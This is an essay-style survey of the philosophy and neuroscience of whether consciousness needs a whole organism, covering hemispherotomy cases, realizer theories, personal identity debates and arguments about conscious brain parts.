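# Whether experience needs a whole organism or can occur in an isolated part

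## The question and its terms

Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about how much of a living creature an experience requires. Some hold that only a whole organism can feel anything. Others think a brain without its body would be enough, or half a brain, or a much smaller piece of tissue in the right state. For a long time they could argue only from thought experiments, but surgery and tissue culture have since produced real cases.

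*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a girl with epilepsy that drugs did not control. A stroke around the time of birth had damaged her left hemisphere and caused the epilepsy. Surgeons performed a hemispherotomy, cutting the fibres that joined the left hemisphere to the right one and to the structures beneath it, including the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) and the brainstem. The left hemisphere stayed in her skull with its blood supply. A year later, clinicians recorded the electrical activity of both hemispheres while she was awake. The left one was still active, though with slow waves like those of deep sleep. Children who have had this operation can usually say how they feel, but their reports come from the connected hemisphere, and nothing that happens in the isolated one can reach the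 mouth or the hands. It is an open question whether the isolated hemisphere has any experiences.

A phenomenal experience is a state that there is something it is like to be in, such as having a toothache or tasting coffee. Philosophers call its felt qualities qualia. The subject is whatever has the experience, a definition left broad because philosophers dispute what sort of thing a subject is. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, discusses both the "animalist" claim that we are biological organisms and a theory on which experiences have no subject at all. In the girl's case, if her left hemisphere were conscious, it might be a second subject with interests of its own, or she might be one subject with two streams of awareness, only one of which she can talk about. Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), raise both possibilities without choosing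 between them.

A subsystem is a proper part of an organism, brain or computer system that carries out some process of its own, such as a brain hemisphere or a small circuit that responds to faces. It is an embedded part while it is connected and working inside the whole, and an isolated part once it has lost its working connections to the rest.

### Three questions about a part

Three questions are easy to confuse here. Could an isolated part have any experience at all? Would its experience be the same one it contributed to while embedded in the whole? And does the part already have an experience of its own while it is embedded? A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others.

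If a surgeon removed the visual cortex of someone looking at an apple and kept it active, the cortex might have some experience, but not that of seeing an apple, since seeing the thing as an apple, a little way off and within reach, may have depended on other areas. A hemisphere might begin to have an experience only when it is cut from the other, so that one subject, the whole brain, becomes two. Conversely, an embedded circuit might have a faint experience of its own that ends when the surgeon cuts it free, because the activity behind it depended on signals from elsewhere.

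Proof that the girl's left hemisphere is conscious would therefore not show that ordinary brains contain many small subjects. Similarly, a part that feels nothing by itself while embedded in a brain might still feel something in a dish.

### Where the cut falls

Isolation can mean separation from several things. A brain in a living body can lose contact with its surroundings, as it largely does during dreaming, when it blocks most sensory signals and inhibits the neurons that drive movement. A brain can also be separated from its body, as when experimenters remove an animal's brain and supply it with fluid and oxygen. Or one part of the brain can be disconnected from the rest, as in hemispherotomy.

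Evidence about one of these cuts is weak evidence about the others. Dreams suggest that experience can go on without much present contact with the world, but the dreamer still has a working cortex, thalamus and brainstem, and a body. Clark, in *Spreading the Joy?*, asks whether the minimal physical basis of some experiences lies wholly in the head or also includes the body and the world. He concludes that it probably lies in the head, but it could still include nearly all of the head.

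The surgery also isolates the hemisphere less completely in practice than in theory. Bayne and colleagues mention that some fibres running through the hypothalamus and the crossing of the optic nerves may survive a hemispherotomy, and that in some patients the isolated cortex still receives input from the organ of smell. The hemisphere always keeps its blood supply, so it is isolated only in its nerve connections and still depends on the body to stay alive.

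Bayne and colleagues call the limiting case an island of awareness, meaning a conscious system that receives no sensory input and can produce no motor output. The term covers both a whole brain in a vessel and a hemisphere in a skull. It excludes patients who lie motionless after a brain injury but can still follow spoken instructions in their imagination, because they evidently hear. It could also apply to a cerebral organoid, a small brain-like structure that researchers grow from stem cells. An organoid never had any sensory or motor connections, so it raises the further question of whether experience requires past contact with the world even if it requires no present contact.

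### Causal and constitutive conditions

In an intact brain, systems in the brainstem keep the cortex excitable. Without their input, the cortex tends to fall into slow, sleep-like waves. Neuroscientists therefore often call these systems "enabling factors" for consciousness. Bayne and colleagues point out that this phrase can mean two things.

On the causal reading, brainstem arousal causes the experience but is not part of it, just as lightning can start a forest fire that a cigarette could also have started. On the constitutive reading, arousal is part of what the experience consists in, and nothing that merely excites the cortex could take its place. Block, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), illustrates the difference with a banana, which needs air and light to exist but does not contain them as it contains carbon, hydrogen and oxygen.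 He classes blood flow in the brain as a causal condition of consciousness and thinks activity in the upper brainstem is "much more plausibly" a constitutive one. Bayne and colleagues leave the question open. They also consider a mixed answer, on which the brainstem and some thalamic nuclei only excite the cortex, while other thalamic nuclei, which bind distant cortical areas together, are part of the basis of experience itself.

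Whether the girl's isolated left hemisphere could be conscious depends partly on whether arousal only causes experience or is part of what constitutes it. If arousal is only a cause, an electrical or chemical stimulus might replace it, and cortex alone might then be enough for an experience. If arousal is constitutive, her isolated hemisphere cannot be conscious however strongly anyone stimulates it, although a whole brain outside its body still could be.

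Someone trying to build artificial experience can use the same distinction to decide what to leave out. The design can omit a causal condition if something else produces the same effect, as a pump can replace a heart, but it must include every constitutive condition. A designer who left out a constitutive condition, thinking it was merely causal, would build a device that feels nothing.

Ordinary evidence from brain damage does not show whether something is a cause of an experience or a constituent of it, since removing either ends the experience. A better test would be to supply the excitation by other means and see whether the experience comes back. With an isolated hemisphere, however, no one can report whether it has.

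### Core and total realizers

Functionalism offers another way to ask how much of an organism a feeling needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines pains, beliefs and desires by the role each state plays in the system it belongs to, whatever the state's internal constitution. In its simplified example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to stop and, where no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. If activity in C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre) plays this role in humans, it realizes pain in them. A silicon state with the same role would realize pain in an android.

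C-fibres cannot play this role on their own. They need other parts of the nervous system to produce the belief, the anxiety and the wince. Sydney Shoemaker therefore distinguished two kinds of realizer in 1981, which Wilson (2001) defines in *Two Views of Realization*. The core realizer is the state of the specific part of the system that we most readily identify as playing the crucial causal role. The total realizer is a state of the larger system that is sufficient for the property. It includes the core realizer and everything else the core needs to play its role.

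Wilson's clearest example is blood pressure. A strong heart and clogged arteries might be the core realizer of a reading of 120 over 80, but they produce that reading only within the rest of the circulatory system. The total realizer is the state of the whole system. This excludes the patient's hair colour, which has nothing to do with circulation. It also excludes the oxygen in the air, which is a background condition because circulation depends on it but it is not a state of the circulatory system.

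On Wilson's account, the system that contains the total realizer may be smaller than the organism, as the circulatory system is, so functionalism does not by itself require a whole animal. Wilson also holds that the choice of a core realizer depends partly on what we already know and which question we are asking. We therefore have no special reason to locate an experience in a brain region just because that region stands out in a scan.

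Block makes a similar distinction for brain tissue. The core neural basis of an experience is the part that distinguishes it from other experiences, such as seeing a face from seeing a house, while the total neural basis is what suffices for the experience. The fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe, becomes active when people see or imagine faces, and is a good candidate for the core neural basis of seeing a face. Block has never heard anyone claim that a face area "kept alive in a bottle" would experience a face or anything else. He cites evidence that all experiences share one background, which the isolated area would lack. This background involves the connections between the cortex and the upper brainstem, including the thalamus.

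The dispute over parts and wholes is largely about the size of this total basis. A more neutral term for the basis is the minimal sufficient system, the smallest system whose activity is enough for an experience to occur. Functionalists and their opponents can both look for it, though they will accept different substitutes. Functionalists see a constitutive condition as a role that something has to fill, and a chip might fill it. Someone who identifies consciousness with its neural basis, as Block does for the sake of argument, can't assume that a chip could be a substitute.

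The size of the minimal sufficient system matters a great deal to anyone who favours making hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible from given resources. (The EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman.) The obvious way to save resources is to leave out whatever isn't needed for pleasure, such as limbs, digestion, and perhaps sight and memory. How much can be left out depends on whether an isolated part can have any experience at all. If a small circuit is enough, a given amount of matter could hold a great many of them. If pleasure needs a whole organism or a full substitute for one, most of the saving is lost, and bare pleasure circuits would produce no pleasure however many were made.

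### Evidence without a report

Researchers normally find out about experience from what people say and do. An isolated part can't say or do anything, and Block shows that reports can leave the question open even when the part is still in place. A patient known as G.K. could identify an object on either side of him, but when there were objects on both sides, he reported only the one on the right. Brain scans showed that a face on the left, which he denied seeing, activated his face area almost as much as a face he reported. He may have had an experience he did not know about. Or he may have had none, either because the face area is only a portion of the core basis or because some other portion of the total basis was missing. All of these hypotheses predict that G.K. will report no face.

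Block contrasts this with the study of water. Chemists can draw conclusions about water too distant for anyone ever to observe, because nobody thinks that our access to water is part of what water is. Few people are sure whether our access to experience is part of what experience is. Block favours the theory that makes psychology and neuroscience fit together best, and he argues that existing evidence supports experience without access. This is an inference to the best explanation, and anyone who thinks that a state is unconscious if nobody can access it will want to resist it.

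When a part cannot report experience, the available kinds of evidence address the question in different ways. Conceptual arguments can show that a claim about parts contradicts itself or follows from a particular idea of what a subject is, but they cannot establish how a given piece of tissue behaves. Thought experiments mainly help show what a principle implies in cases that no surgeon could produce. Scientific theories make predictions about isolated parts. For instance, integrated information theory measures consciousness by a system's causal power over itself, and it predicts that isolated pieces of brain will be conscious to varying degrees. But investigators test such theories mostly on people who can report, so applying them to a part that cannot is an extrapolation.

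People who wake from a dream or from ketamine anaesthesia can describe afterwards what they experienced while out of contact with their surroundings. Their reports are strong evidence about the effects of losing that contact, but they all come from whole brains that later regained it. The girl's left hemisphere never will, so researchers have to rely on electrical signs of consciousness that they have checked against other people's reports and then extend these signs step by step to cases without reports. Bayne and colleagues compare this to the way physicists developed reliable thermometers before they understood heat. The signs can mislead, however. Colombo and colleagues note that people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite having prominent slow brain waves that usually accompany unconsciousness.

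During electrical stimulation of the brain, the patient can immediately describe what a current at one spot made her feel. But her report comes from the whole patient, so it shows what the spot contributes as part of her brain and leaves open what it could do alone. Tissue grown in the laboratory, such as a brain organoid, is completely isolated from the start, so researchers have no earlier reports from the same tissue to check a measurement against. Bayne and colleagues warn that an organoid's activity might resemble a human brain's without any experience, or that an organoid might be conscious through patterns of activity that nobody would recognise.

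## Whether an experience needs an owner, and whether a part can be one

Some philosophers think that an experience in a piece of tissue need not be anyone's. Others think every experience must belong to someone, and some of them add that only a whole person or animal can have experiences, so no part of one could feel anything.

### Hume's separate perceptions

In the 1730s many philosophers held that a sensation or thought must inhere in a substance, namely a soul. David Hume called sensations, feelings and thoughts "perceptions" and denied that they needed anything to inhere in. He argues from two principles in *Of the immateriality of the soul*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. The first is that whatever we can clearly conceive may exist. The second is that if one thing differs from another, we can distinguish them and so separate them in imagination. A pain differs from the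 sight of a table and from everything else in the universe, so we can conceive of it existing by itself. It could therefore exist by itself, with nothing to support it.

In the next section of the *Treatise*, *Of personal identity*, Hume applies this to the self. When he looks inward he finds heat or cold, love or hatred, pain or pleasure, but never a self in addition to them. He concludes that a mind is a bundle of perceptions linked by cause and effect, and compares it to a commonwealth that survives changes in its members. Removing a perception from a mind would then only break its relations with the others, which Hume does not consider absurd.

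Hume goes furthest in an appendix of 1740, where he imagines a mind reduced "even below the life of an oyster", with a single perception such as thirst or hunger. He asks whether we conceive of anything there besides the perception, and expects us to say no. Anyone who hopes to build a device that feels pleasure and does nothing else is imagining something similar.

The argument shows at most that a solitary thirst involves no contradiction. Hume himself thought that our perceptions depend on our organs and nerves, because pressing one eye with a finger makes us see everything double. It is also doubtful that everything we can conceive of could exist. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water that contains no hydrogen, but such water could not exist. If upper brainstem activity is a constitutive condition of thirst, then thirst without it is also impossible, even if we can easily imagine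 it.

After separating the perceptions, Hume could not explain what joins them into one mind, and he admitted in the appendix that "this difficulty is too hard for my understanding". He wrote that there would be no difficulty if perceptions inhered in something simple, or if the mind perceived some real connection among them.

On the view in Taylor (2019), an experience can't be separated from its subject as Hume thought. An experience is an event that consists of a substance having a property at a time, so a toothache without a subject would be like a walk without a walker. But a substance here is only a thing that has properties. Unless we add a further condition on what can have experiences, the subject might be a brain or a lump of cortex.

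### P. F. Strawson's persons

P. F. Strawson's *Individuals* (1959) contains the best-known reply to the idea of unowned experiences. Strawson imagines a "no-ownership" theorist, who accepts that your experiences depend causally on one particular body. For instance, you see only when its eyes are open. This dependence is contingent, since your experiences might have depended on another body. The theorist thinks people mistake it for ownership by an inner self, whose experiences could not have been anyone else's.

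Strawson objects that the theorist cannot state the contingent fact without mentioning an owner. Steve Bayne (2001) quotes the argument in *Strawson on Persons (1959)*. The claim that all experiences depend on body B is false, because other people's do not. It is trivially true that all the experiences that depend on B depend on B. The theorist means that all *my* experiences depend on B, and "my" brings back the owner he wanted to remove.

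Strawson holds that experiences belong to persons, by which he means things that have both mental and bodily characteristics. In a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003) quotes, he argues that we can refer to a particular experience only as the experience of some identified person, and that it is therefore logically impossible for someone else to have had it. He adds that we can ascribe experiences to ourselves only if we are prepared to ascribe them to others. To do that we have to pick the others out, which we could not do if they were bodiless egos.

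Each step has its critics. The MIT handout suggests that the theorist could drop "my" and say "all *these* experiences depend on B". It also argues that even if we could identify a place only by the object occupying it, another object might have occupied that place. In the same way, an experience that we identify through Mary might have belonged to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* asks why a no-ownership theorist should have to explain why people believe in owners. Zemach, in *Strawson's transcendental deduction*, accuses Strawson of confusing two kinds of necessity. Whatever we correctly describe as "Mary's pain" must be Mary's, just as every husband must have a spouse. It does not follow that this particular pain had to be hers, or that this particular man had to marry. Zemach thinks we can tell mental events apart in the same way as physical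 events.

Even if Strawson is right, his argument does not exclude parts. It counts against owners that have no location, and a hemisphere or an organoid has one. We can refer to "whatever experience is going on in the tissue in that dish" without first identifying a person. A part would have more difficulty meeting his requirement that there be "logically adequate" criteria in behaviour for ascribing at least some mental states to others, because an isolated part shows no behaviour at all.

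### Galen Strawson's minimal subject

Strawson's son Galen agrees that experiences have owners, but he does not mean that the owner is the whole human being. In *What is the relation between an experience, the subject of the experience, and the content of the experience?*, he takes it as a necessary truth that an experience has a subject. He uses "subject" in what he calls a thin sense, in which a subject exists only while it is having an experience. When a person falls into dreamless sleep, the thin subject no longer exists, although the person does. Strawson also argues that the experience, its thin subject and its content are the same thing.

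In *The I in Me*, a review of Strawson's book *Selves*, Nagel (2009) explains that Strawson is a materialist who thinks that your experiences are events in your brain and that any self that is their subject must be in the brain too. The word "I" sometimes refers to this inner subject and sometimes to the public human being.

If Strawson is right, whether a part could own an experience is not a separate question from whether the experience could occur in it. If thirst occurred in an isolated piece of cortex, there would automatically be a subject there for as long as the thirst lasted. This removes an objection to small subjects, but it isn't evidence that they exist, and we can't use the theory to find out which pieces of cortex thirst can occur in.

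### The argument that only whole creatures feel

In section 281 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein remarks that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees or is blind, is conscious or unconscious. Other animals can qualify. He later contrasts a stone, which we cannot imagine in pain, with a wriggling fly, which at once seems capable of pain. He adds that when someone's hand hurts, we look into his face and comfort him, not the hand.

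Maxwell Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, turned this remark into a criticism of neuroscience in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They were criticising statements such as Francis Crick's that what you see is what your brain "believes" is there. Their argument starts from how words like "pain" get their meaning. We learn to say that others are in pain when they groan, limp or nurse an injured leg. Bennett and Hacker hold that such behaviour is a criterion of pain, which means that it partly fixes what the word means, and not just a symptom that we have learned from experience to associate with pain. A brain cannot groan or limp, and nothing it does would count as nursing an injury. They conclude that neither "this brain is in pain" nor "this brain is not in pain" makes sense. On their view, a brain likewise neither sees nor is blind.

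They call the mistake the mereological fallacy, from the Greek for "part", because it ascribes to a part something that makes sense only for the whole. They accept that some predicates apply to both, since a man with a sunburnt face is sunburnt and so is his face. But they think seeing, believing and being in pain are like flying, which an aeroplane does but its engines do not. No experiment could show they are wrong, because an experiment needs a meaningful hypothesis to test.

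In *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007), Daniel Dennett and John Searle replied to them. Dennett agreed with part of the argument, and had himself cited section 281 in 1969 when he argued that pains belong to persons and not to their brains. But he defended scientists who say, in a reduced sense, that brain parts believe or guess, because this helps them explain how the whole person believes and guesses. We speak similarly of a chess computer when we say it wants to protect its queen. Dennett argued that it is up to scientists to find out whether such talk is useful, and that philosophers can't rule it out because it sounds wrong to them.

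Dennett's reply works better for belief than for pain. A circuit can do part of what believing involves, such as storing information, so we can see what "believing" in a reduced sense would mean. It is much less clear what it would mean for a circuit to hurt in a reduced sense. If his earlier view of pain is right, an isolated circuit does not hurt at all.

Searle instead accused Bennett and Hacker of confusing the grounds on which we ascribe pain with the pain itself. He argued that we may need behaviour to teach the word "pain" and to recognise that others are in pain, but what we recognise is a feeling. He also distinguished where a conscious process occurs from who its subject is. On this distinction, someone who says that a process of seeing takes place in the brain is not saying that the brain sees, and so commits no fallacy. Bennett and Hacker replied that they had never identified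 pain with behaviour, and that a pain is located where the sufferer points, such as in the foot.

### Whether a rule about words can settle it

Even if Bennett and Hacker are right about how we use the word "pain", our usage doesn't settle whether pain can occur in an isolated part. We say that a dog digests its dinner, and it would be odd to say this of a spoonful of the dog's gastric juice, but the juice will still dissolve meat in a warm flask.

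Their rule also leaves the hardest clinical question open. Under it, we cannot say that the hemisphere isolated by the girl's hemispherotomy hurts. But she is a living human being, and so the right kind of thing to have pains, which means we can still ask whether she has a pain that she cannot report because of activity in that hemisphere. This is nearly the question we began with, except that the owner of the pain is now the girl.

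A follower of Wittgenstein can also ask what would count as her having a pain that she can neither show nor notice. Saying that the hemisphere would contain "the same thing" that we have when we are in pain doesn't answer the question. Wittgenstein compares this to explaining "it is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock, which fails because knowing what the words mean on Earth doesn't give them a meaning on the sun.

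This is the strongest point on Bennett and Hacker's side, but how much it supports them depends on what pain is. The time of day depends on where the sun stands in the sky, so nothing could make it five o'clock on the sun. Pain, by contrast, seems to depend on some state of the nervous system. If researchers could identify the total neural basis of pain, the question of whether the isolated tissue contained it would have a clear meaning. Finding that basis requires theory and experiment.

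So we can conclude from ordinary usage that a scientist who writes "the cortex sees" has not yet explained what she means, but not that there is no experience in the cortex.

### A brain between two bodies

The argument over ownership parallels the argument over what we are. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism, a view Eric Olson defends in *The Human Animal* (1997). There is an animal sitting in your chair, and it has your brain, so presumably it thinks. If you were not that animal, two things would be thinking your thoughts, and you could not tell which of them was you.

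Animalism is the view that we are organisms. It leaves open whether things other than organisms can have experiences.

Mark Johnston's *Remnant Persons* (2016) describes a hypothetical case in which a brain goes on thinking after surgeons remove it from one body and before they put it into another. Johnston calls the thinker at this stage a remnant person. A bare brain does not seem to be an organism, and a cerebrum without a brainstem seems even less like one. So if you are an organism, you are apparently not the remnant person, and we need some other explanation of where the remnant person came from.

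One possibility is that the surgeons created the remnant person. Johnston finds this incredible, because all they did was remove tissue that had been supporting the brain. Removing a tumour might allow a person to exist for the first time if the tumour had been suppressing all mental life, but a torso does not do that. The other possibility is that the remnant person was there all along, inside the animal. In that case, two things were thinking your thoughts before the operation, which is the same result animalists use as an objection to their opponents' views.

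Animalists have several replies. Peter van Inwagen, in *Material Beings* (1990), treats a living brain in a vat as a human organism that has lost nearly everything else, so you would go with your brain. That is less plausible for a cerebrum alone, since the brainstem regulates breathing and circulation. Olson has explored the more drastic reply that, strictly speaking, brains do not exist. An animalist could also accept that the surgeons created a new thinker, just as sawing a plank in half makes two planks without adding any wood. If maximality holds for conscious things, so that a large part of a conscious thing is not itself a conscious thing, separating the part could be enough to make it a subject.

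In *We Are Not Human Beings* (2012), Derek Parfit defends the opposite view, that a person is the part of a human animal that does the conscious thinking. The animal thinks only in the sense that it has a part that thinks, so the person and the animal are not two independent thinkers. If surgeons moved your brain, you would go with it. Parfit therefore accepts that an embedded part can be a subject, but he means a part large enough to think, remember and control a body. His view does not support the idea that a small pleasure circuit is a subject.

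Sydney Shoemaker tries to keep the person distinct from the animal without implying that there are two thinkers. In a two-part paper with Galen Strawson, he argues that a person and an animal can share the same matter but differ in what each can survive. On this view, the physical properties that determine mental states belong only to the person.

### Who has the pain, and whether there is one

Suppose your brain is between bodies during a transplant, and a surgeon carelessly stimulates the stump of a nerve that used to carry pain signals from your face. Parfit would say that if this hurts, it hurts you. Most animalists would say it hurts someone or something else. Galen Strawson would say there is a subject for as long as the pain lasts, whether or not we call that subject you. They disagree about who has the pain, but they can all agree that something feels it and that the surgeon should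 have used an anaesthetic.

They can agree because Johnston assumes in his story that the brain stays conscious. His objection to animalism depends on that assumption, so the story can't also be evidence that the assumption is true. If experience required a living body, there would be no pain while the brain was between bodies, and no remnant person either. Animalism gives us no reason to expect this result, but Parfit's view doesn't rule it out.

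The number of owners does not determine how much pain there is. One philosopher may attribute your toothache to the animal, another to the thinking part of the animal, and a third to both, but there is one toothache in each case. Likewise, to work out how much pleasure a device produces, we would need to know how many pleasant experiences occur in it, how intense they are and how long they last, not how many owners they have.

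## Whether parts of a brain are already conscious inside the whole

After surgeons remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere, the patient is usually still conscious. The remaining hemisphere, together with the brainstem and the body, is evidently enough for experience. That hemisphere was already active before the operation, so perhaps it already had experiences of its own, alongside those of the whole patient. If so, an animalist can't say that the surgeons in Johnston's case of a brain between two bodies made the brain a subject by separating it.

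### From one hemisphere to billions of minds

In *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, Blackmon (2016) argues that each healthy hemisphere is already conscious while it is part of the whole brain. He assumes that a physical thing's phenomenal properties supervene on its intrinsic physical properties, meaning that two things with all the same intrinsic physical properties must also be alike in what they feel, if they feel anything. A thing's intrinsic properties, such as its shape, are those it has regardless of what surrounds it or is attached to it. People who identify experiences with brain states are committed to this assumption, and many functionalists and property dualists accept it too.

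His argument then runs as follows:

1. For some patients, there is something it is like to have a hemisphere detached.
2. This "detachment experience" consists of an experience of interacting with the hemisphere, followed by an experience of no longer interacting with it.
3. The experience of interacting supervenes on the intrinsic properties of the part that will survive, which is the other hemisphere or some portion of it.
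4. So the surviving part has experience before the operation as well as after it.

The patient does not have to notice her hemispheres exchanging signals or the moment when they stop. Blackmon compares this to losing a wallet: you can experience the loss by having the wallet and later finding that you lack it. He also thinks that only the surviving part can have experienced interacting. Anything that included some of the other hemisphere would not be interacting with that hemisphere or about to lose it. The same reasoning applies to the Wada test, in which clinicians anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time while the other stays awake. Since either hemisphere can stay awake, he concludes that a normal brain has at least three minds, belonging to the left hemisphere, the right hemisphere and the whole.

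The argument is weakest in its claim about what had the experience of interacting. Someone who loses a tooth first feels the tooth and later feels a gap, and the tooth was part of the person who felt both. In the same way, a patient might see with her whole brain before the operation and with half of it afterwards, and notice that part of her visual field has gone, without there ever having been a second subject. Blackmon anticipates this objection and says he means a thing coming apart from its neighbour, not a thing losing part of itself. But then we don't know that anyone has had a detachment experience in his sense, because we don't know whether the surviving hemisphere had any experience before the operation. We can't find out from the patients' reports, which would be the same on either account.

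A shorter argument does not rely on detachment experiences. The surviving hemisphere is conscious just after the cut, and it had the same intrinsic properties just before. If experience supervenes on intrinsic properties, the hemisphere was already conscious before the cut. The premise that its intrinsic properties stay the same is doubtful, because in a working brain each hemisphere constantly receives signals from the other, and its activity begins to change when they stop. There may be an instant before anything changes, but an experience probably takes longer than an instant. Over the next half second, the isolated hemisphere will no longer be doing exactly what it did while connected.

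This difficulty shrinks with the size of the part that is lost. If a single neuron died, you would almost certainly stay conscious, and the rest of your brain would hardly change. Blackmon therefore extends his argument to minor strokes and ordinary cell death. He thinks that if you could lose a region and stay conscious, the rest of your brain is already conscious. On his view, one mind belongs to all of your brain except neuron 1, another belongs to all of it except neuron 2, and so on for pairs and larger groups. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so there are as many ways to leave out one neuron and nearly four billion trillion ways to leave out two.

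In 1971 Thomas Nagel warned that once we count two minds in one brain, we have no good place to stop counting. Blackmon answers that this only shows we don't know how much brain a mind needs, which was already unknown. He thinks there is a lower limit, and that a single neuron falls below it.

Most of these billions of minds would belong to nearly complete brains. The argument starts with a part that we know would be conscious without the rest, and concludes that it is already conscious inside the whole. Nobody knows whether a face area or a pleasure circuit would be conscious on its own, so the argument gives no reason to think that they have experiences.

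Blackmon considers several objections to the claim that a hemisphere is already conscious while connected to the rest of the brain. A dualist could reject the assumption that experience supervenes on the physical, and say that one immaterial mind interacts with the whole brain before surgery and with half of it afterwards. Another objection is that a connected hemisphere isn't conscious because it isn't a person. Blackmon replies that a dog can be conscious without being a person, and that if connecting a hemisphere destroyed a person, people would come into existence and vanish within minutes during a Wada test.

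A third opponent places the mind in the brainstem, which both hemispheres share, so that losing a hemisphere is like losing a sense organ. Blackmon objects that all of the prefrontal cortex's planning and self-control would then be unconscious. He also points out that a brainstem can lose cells, so the argument about many minds could apply there too. But his opponent could claim more modestly that a hemisphere is conscious only together with the brainstem. That fits the patients equally well, because they all still have a brainstem.

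### The amputated finger

Trenton Merricks uses similar reasoning to reach almost the opposite conclusion. In *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience* (1998), he attacks the principle that a thing's intrinsic properties depend only on its atoms. According to this principle, if some atoms compose a conscious object, any atoms just like them, with the same spatial and causal relations to one another, also compose a conscious object.

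Suppose a woman accidentally slices off her left index finger. The remaining atoms compose a conscious person. Just before the accident, those atoms were arranged in the same way and made up all of her except the finger. Merricks calls this part the finger-complement. If the principle is true, the finger-complement was already conscious. It was not the woman, because it did not include her finger, so there were two conscious beings where she was. The same reasoning about her teeth and toes would add many more. Merricks finds this incredible and concludes that the principle is false.

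Someone might object that an amputation changes the rest of the body, for example because blood starts to clot. Merricks then asks us to imagine that a single atom in the finger vanishes and to compare the remaining atoms just before and just after.

Denying that the finger-complement existed before the accident doesn't help, because the same atoms in the same arrangement would then compose something after the accident but nothing before it, which also contradicts the principle.

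The argument depends on consciousness being intrinsic. Merricks supports this by asking whether a thing could have a given property if it and its parts were all that existed. Nothing could be three feet from a dog in such a world, but it makes sense to suppose that a person could be the only thing in the universe and still be conscious.

If he is right, an embedded part could be a perfect physical duplicate of something conscious and still feel nothing. That avoids a crowd of conscious parts in one brain, but it has a serious drawback. We could not deduce whether an embedded hemisphere was conscious, however much we learned about its atoms and their relations to each other. Moran, in *Living without microphysical supervenience*, finds the argument plausible but recognises that it risks making consciousness mysterious, with differences between material things that nothing explains.

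### Maximality

Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, accepts that the finger-complement is not conscious but attributes this to what it is attached to. Similarly, all of a house except one window is not a second house, though it would have been a house if the window had never existed. Being a house therefore depends partly on not being part of a larger house. Sider calls such properties maximal, and gives being a cat and being a rock as other examples.

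Sider thinks that being conscious is maximal too. In one example, Mary has lost a finger, and Martha is just like her except that she still has it. All of Martha apart from that finger, which Sider calls Martha-minus, is an atom-for-atom duplicate of Mary. On his view, Mary is conscious and Martha-minus is not, only because Martha-minus is part of Martha. This is no more mysterious than one of two identical armies being surrounded while the other is not.

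The argument from a lonely universe does not refute this. Sider notes that a rock could be the only thing in existence, but a duplicate of it in the middle of a boulder would still not be a rock. He also asks what evidence we have that Martha-minus isn't conscious, since it contains a working brain and moves and makes sounds when Martha does. The only reason he can find to deny that it is conscious is that our concept of a conscious being applies only to the largest candidate. We use such concepts because they keep the number of things we count and talk about manageable.

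That still leaves the odd result that one atom in a finger could determine whether something is conscious. Sider agrees that an atom couldn't make the difference between having an inner life like a person's and having none, like a doorknob. So he introduces consciousness*, which is everything consciousness requires of a thing intrinsically, without the maximality rule. Mary and Martha-minus both have it, so the extra finger affects only whether we call the thing conscious.

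Merricks (2003), in *Maximality and Consciousness*, replies that this only renames the crowd. Being conscious* feels the same as being conscious, so Martha's chair still holds a multitude of beings with rich inner lives, none of which could tell by introspection whether it was conscious or only conscious*. He adds that a haircut would destroy some of these beings, because the hair was part of them, while others would survive. Getting a haircut would then be like committing murder, or suicide if you were one of the beings destroyed.

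The haircut is less alarming than it sounds because, as Sider says, the members of the crowd share a brain and have the same thoughts, so they don't have separate lives in the way two people do. If they share one stream of experience and it continues after the haircut, nobody has lost anything worth keeping. But Merricks is right that restricting the word "conscious" to the largest candidate doesn't settle whether something smaller feels pain, and a hemisphere that is merely in pain* would be no better off than one in pain.

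The finger-complement, Martha-minus, has all of Martha's brain, so it is natural to say that they share a single toothache. Her left hemisphere is only part of her brain. If it had an experience, this would probably leave out much of what she sees and feels, and it would be an additional experience. Saying that the hemisphere has no experience while connected, but would have one alone, implies that the connection suppresses an experience. A rule for counting houses can't support that claim about nature. Integrated information theory includes a rule with this effect, but that rule has a separate justification.

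Anyone who thinks that experience depends only on what is inside a thing has to accept that there are many conscious subjects wherever there is one person. This may not be a problem if those subjects share nearly all their parts. Anyone who rejects the extra subjects has to accept either that physical duplicates can differ in consciousness for no physical reason, or that a thing's consciousness depends on what it is attached to. In *On whether being conscious is intrinsic*, Merricks points out that the second option would still leave us to explain why such trivial physical differences in attachment go with differences in consciousness.

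### Putnam's swarm and Block's ships

Functionalists have had their own reasons to deny that parts of a conscious organism are themselves conscious. In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) proposes that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He models an organism as a machine whose current state and sensory inputs fix the probabilities of its next state and of its movements. An organism can feel pain only if its functional organisation includes something like a set of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage. It is in pain when it receives a particular kind of input, to which its preferences give a strongly negative value.

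He then adds a clause saying that no organism that can feel pain can be divided into parts that each have the right kind of organisation. He wants to exclude things like a swarm of bees, which might behave as a unit and satisfy the other conditions. Without the clause, the swarm could be in pain in addition to the bees.

Putnam's clause rules out pain in a whole whose parts qualify for it, whereas Sider's maximality rule counts the whole as conscious and its large parts as not. If each half of a person separately had the organisation needed for pain, Putnam's clause would absurdly imply that a normal person feels no pain at all, while a patient with one hemisphere might. Putnam could reply that a person does not divide in this way. The two hemispheres share a brainstem and one set of damage sensors, and each depends on the other for much of what it does.

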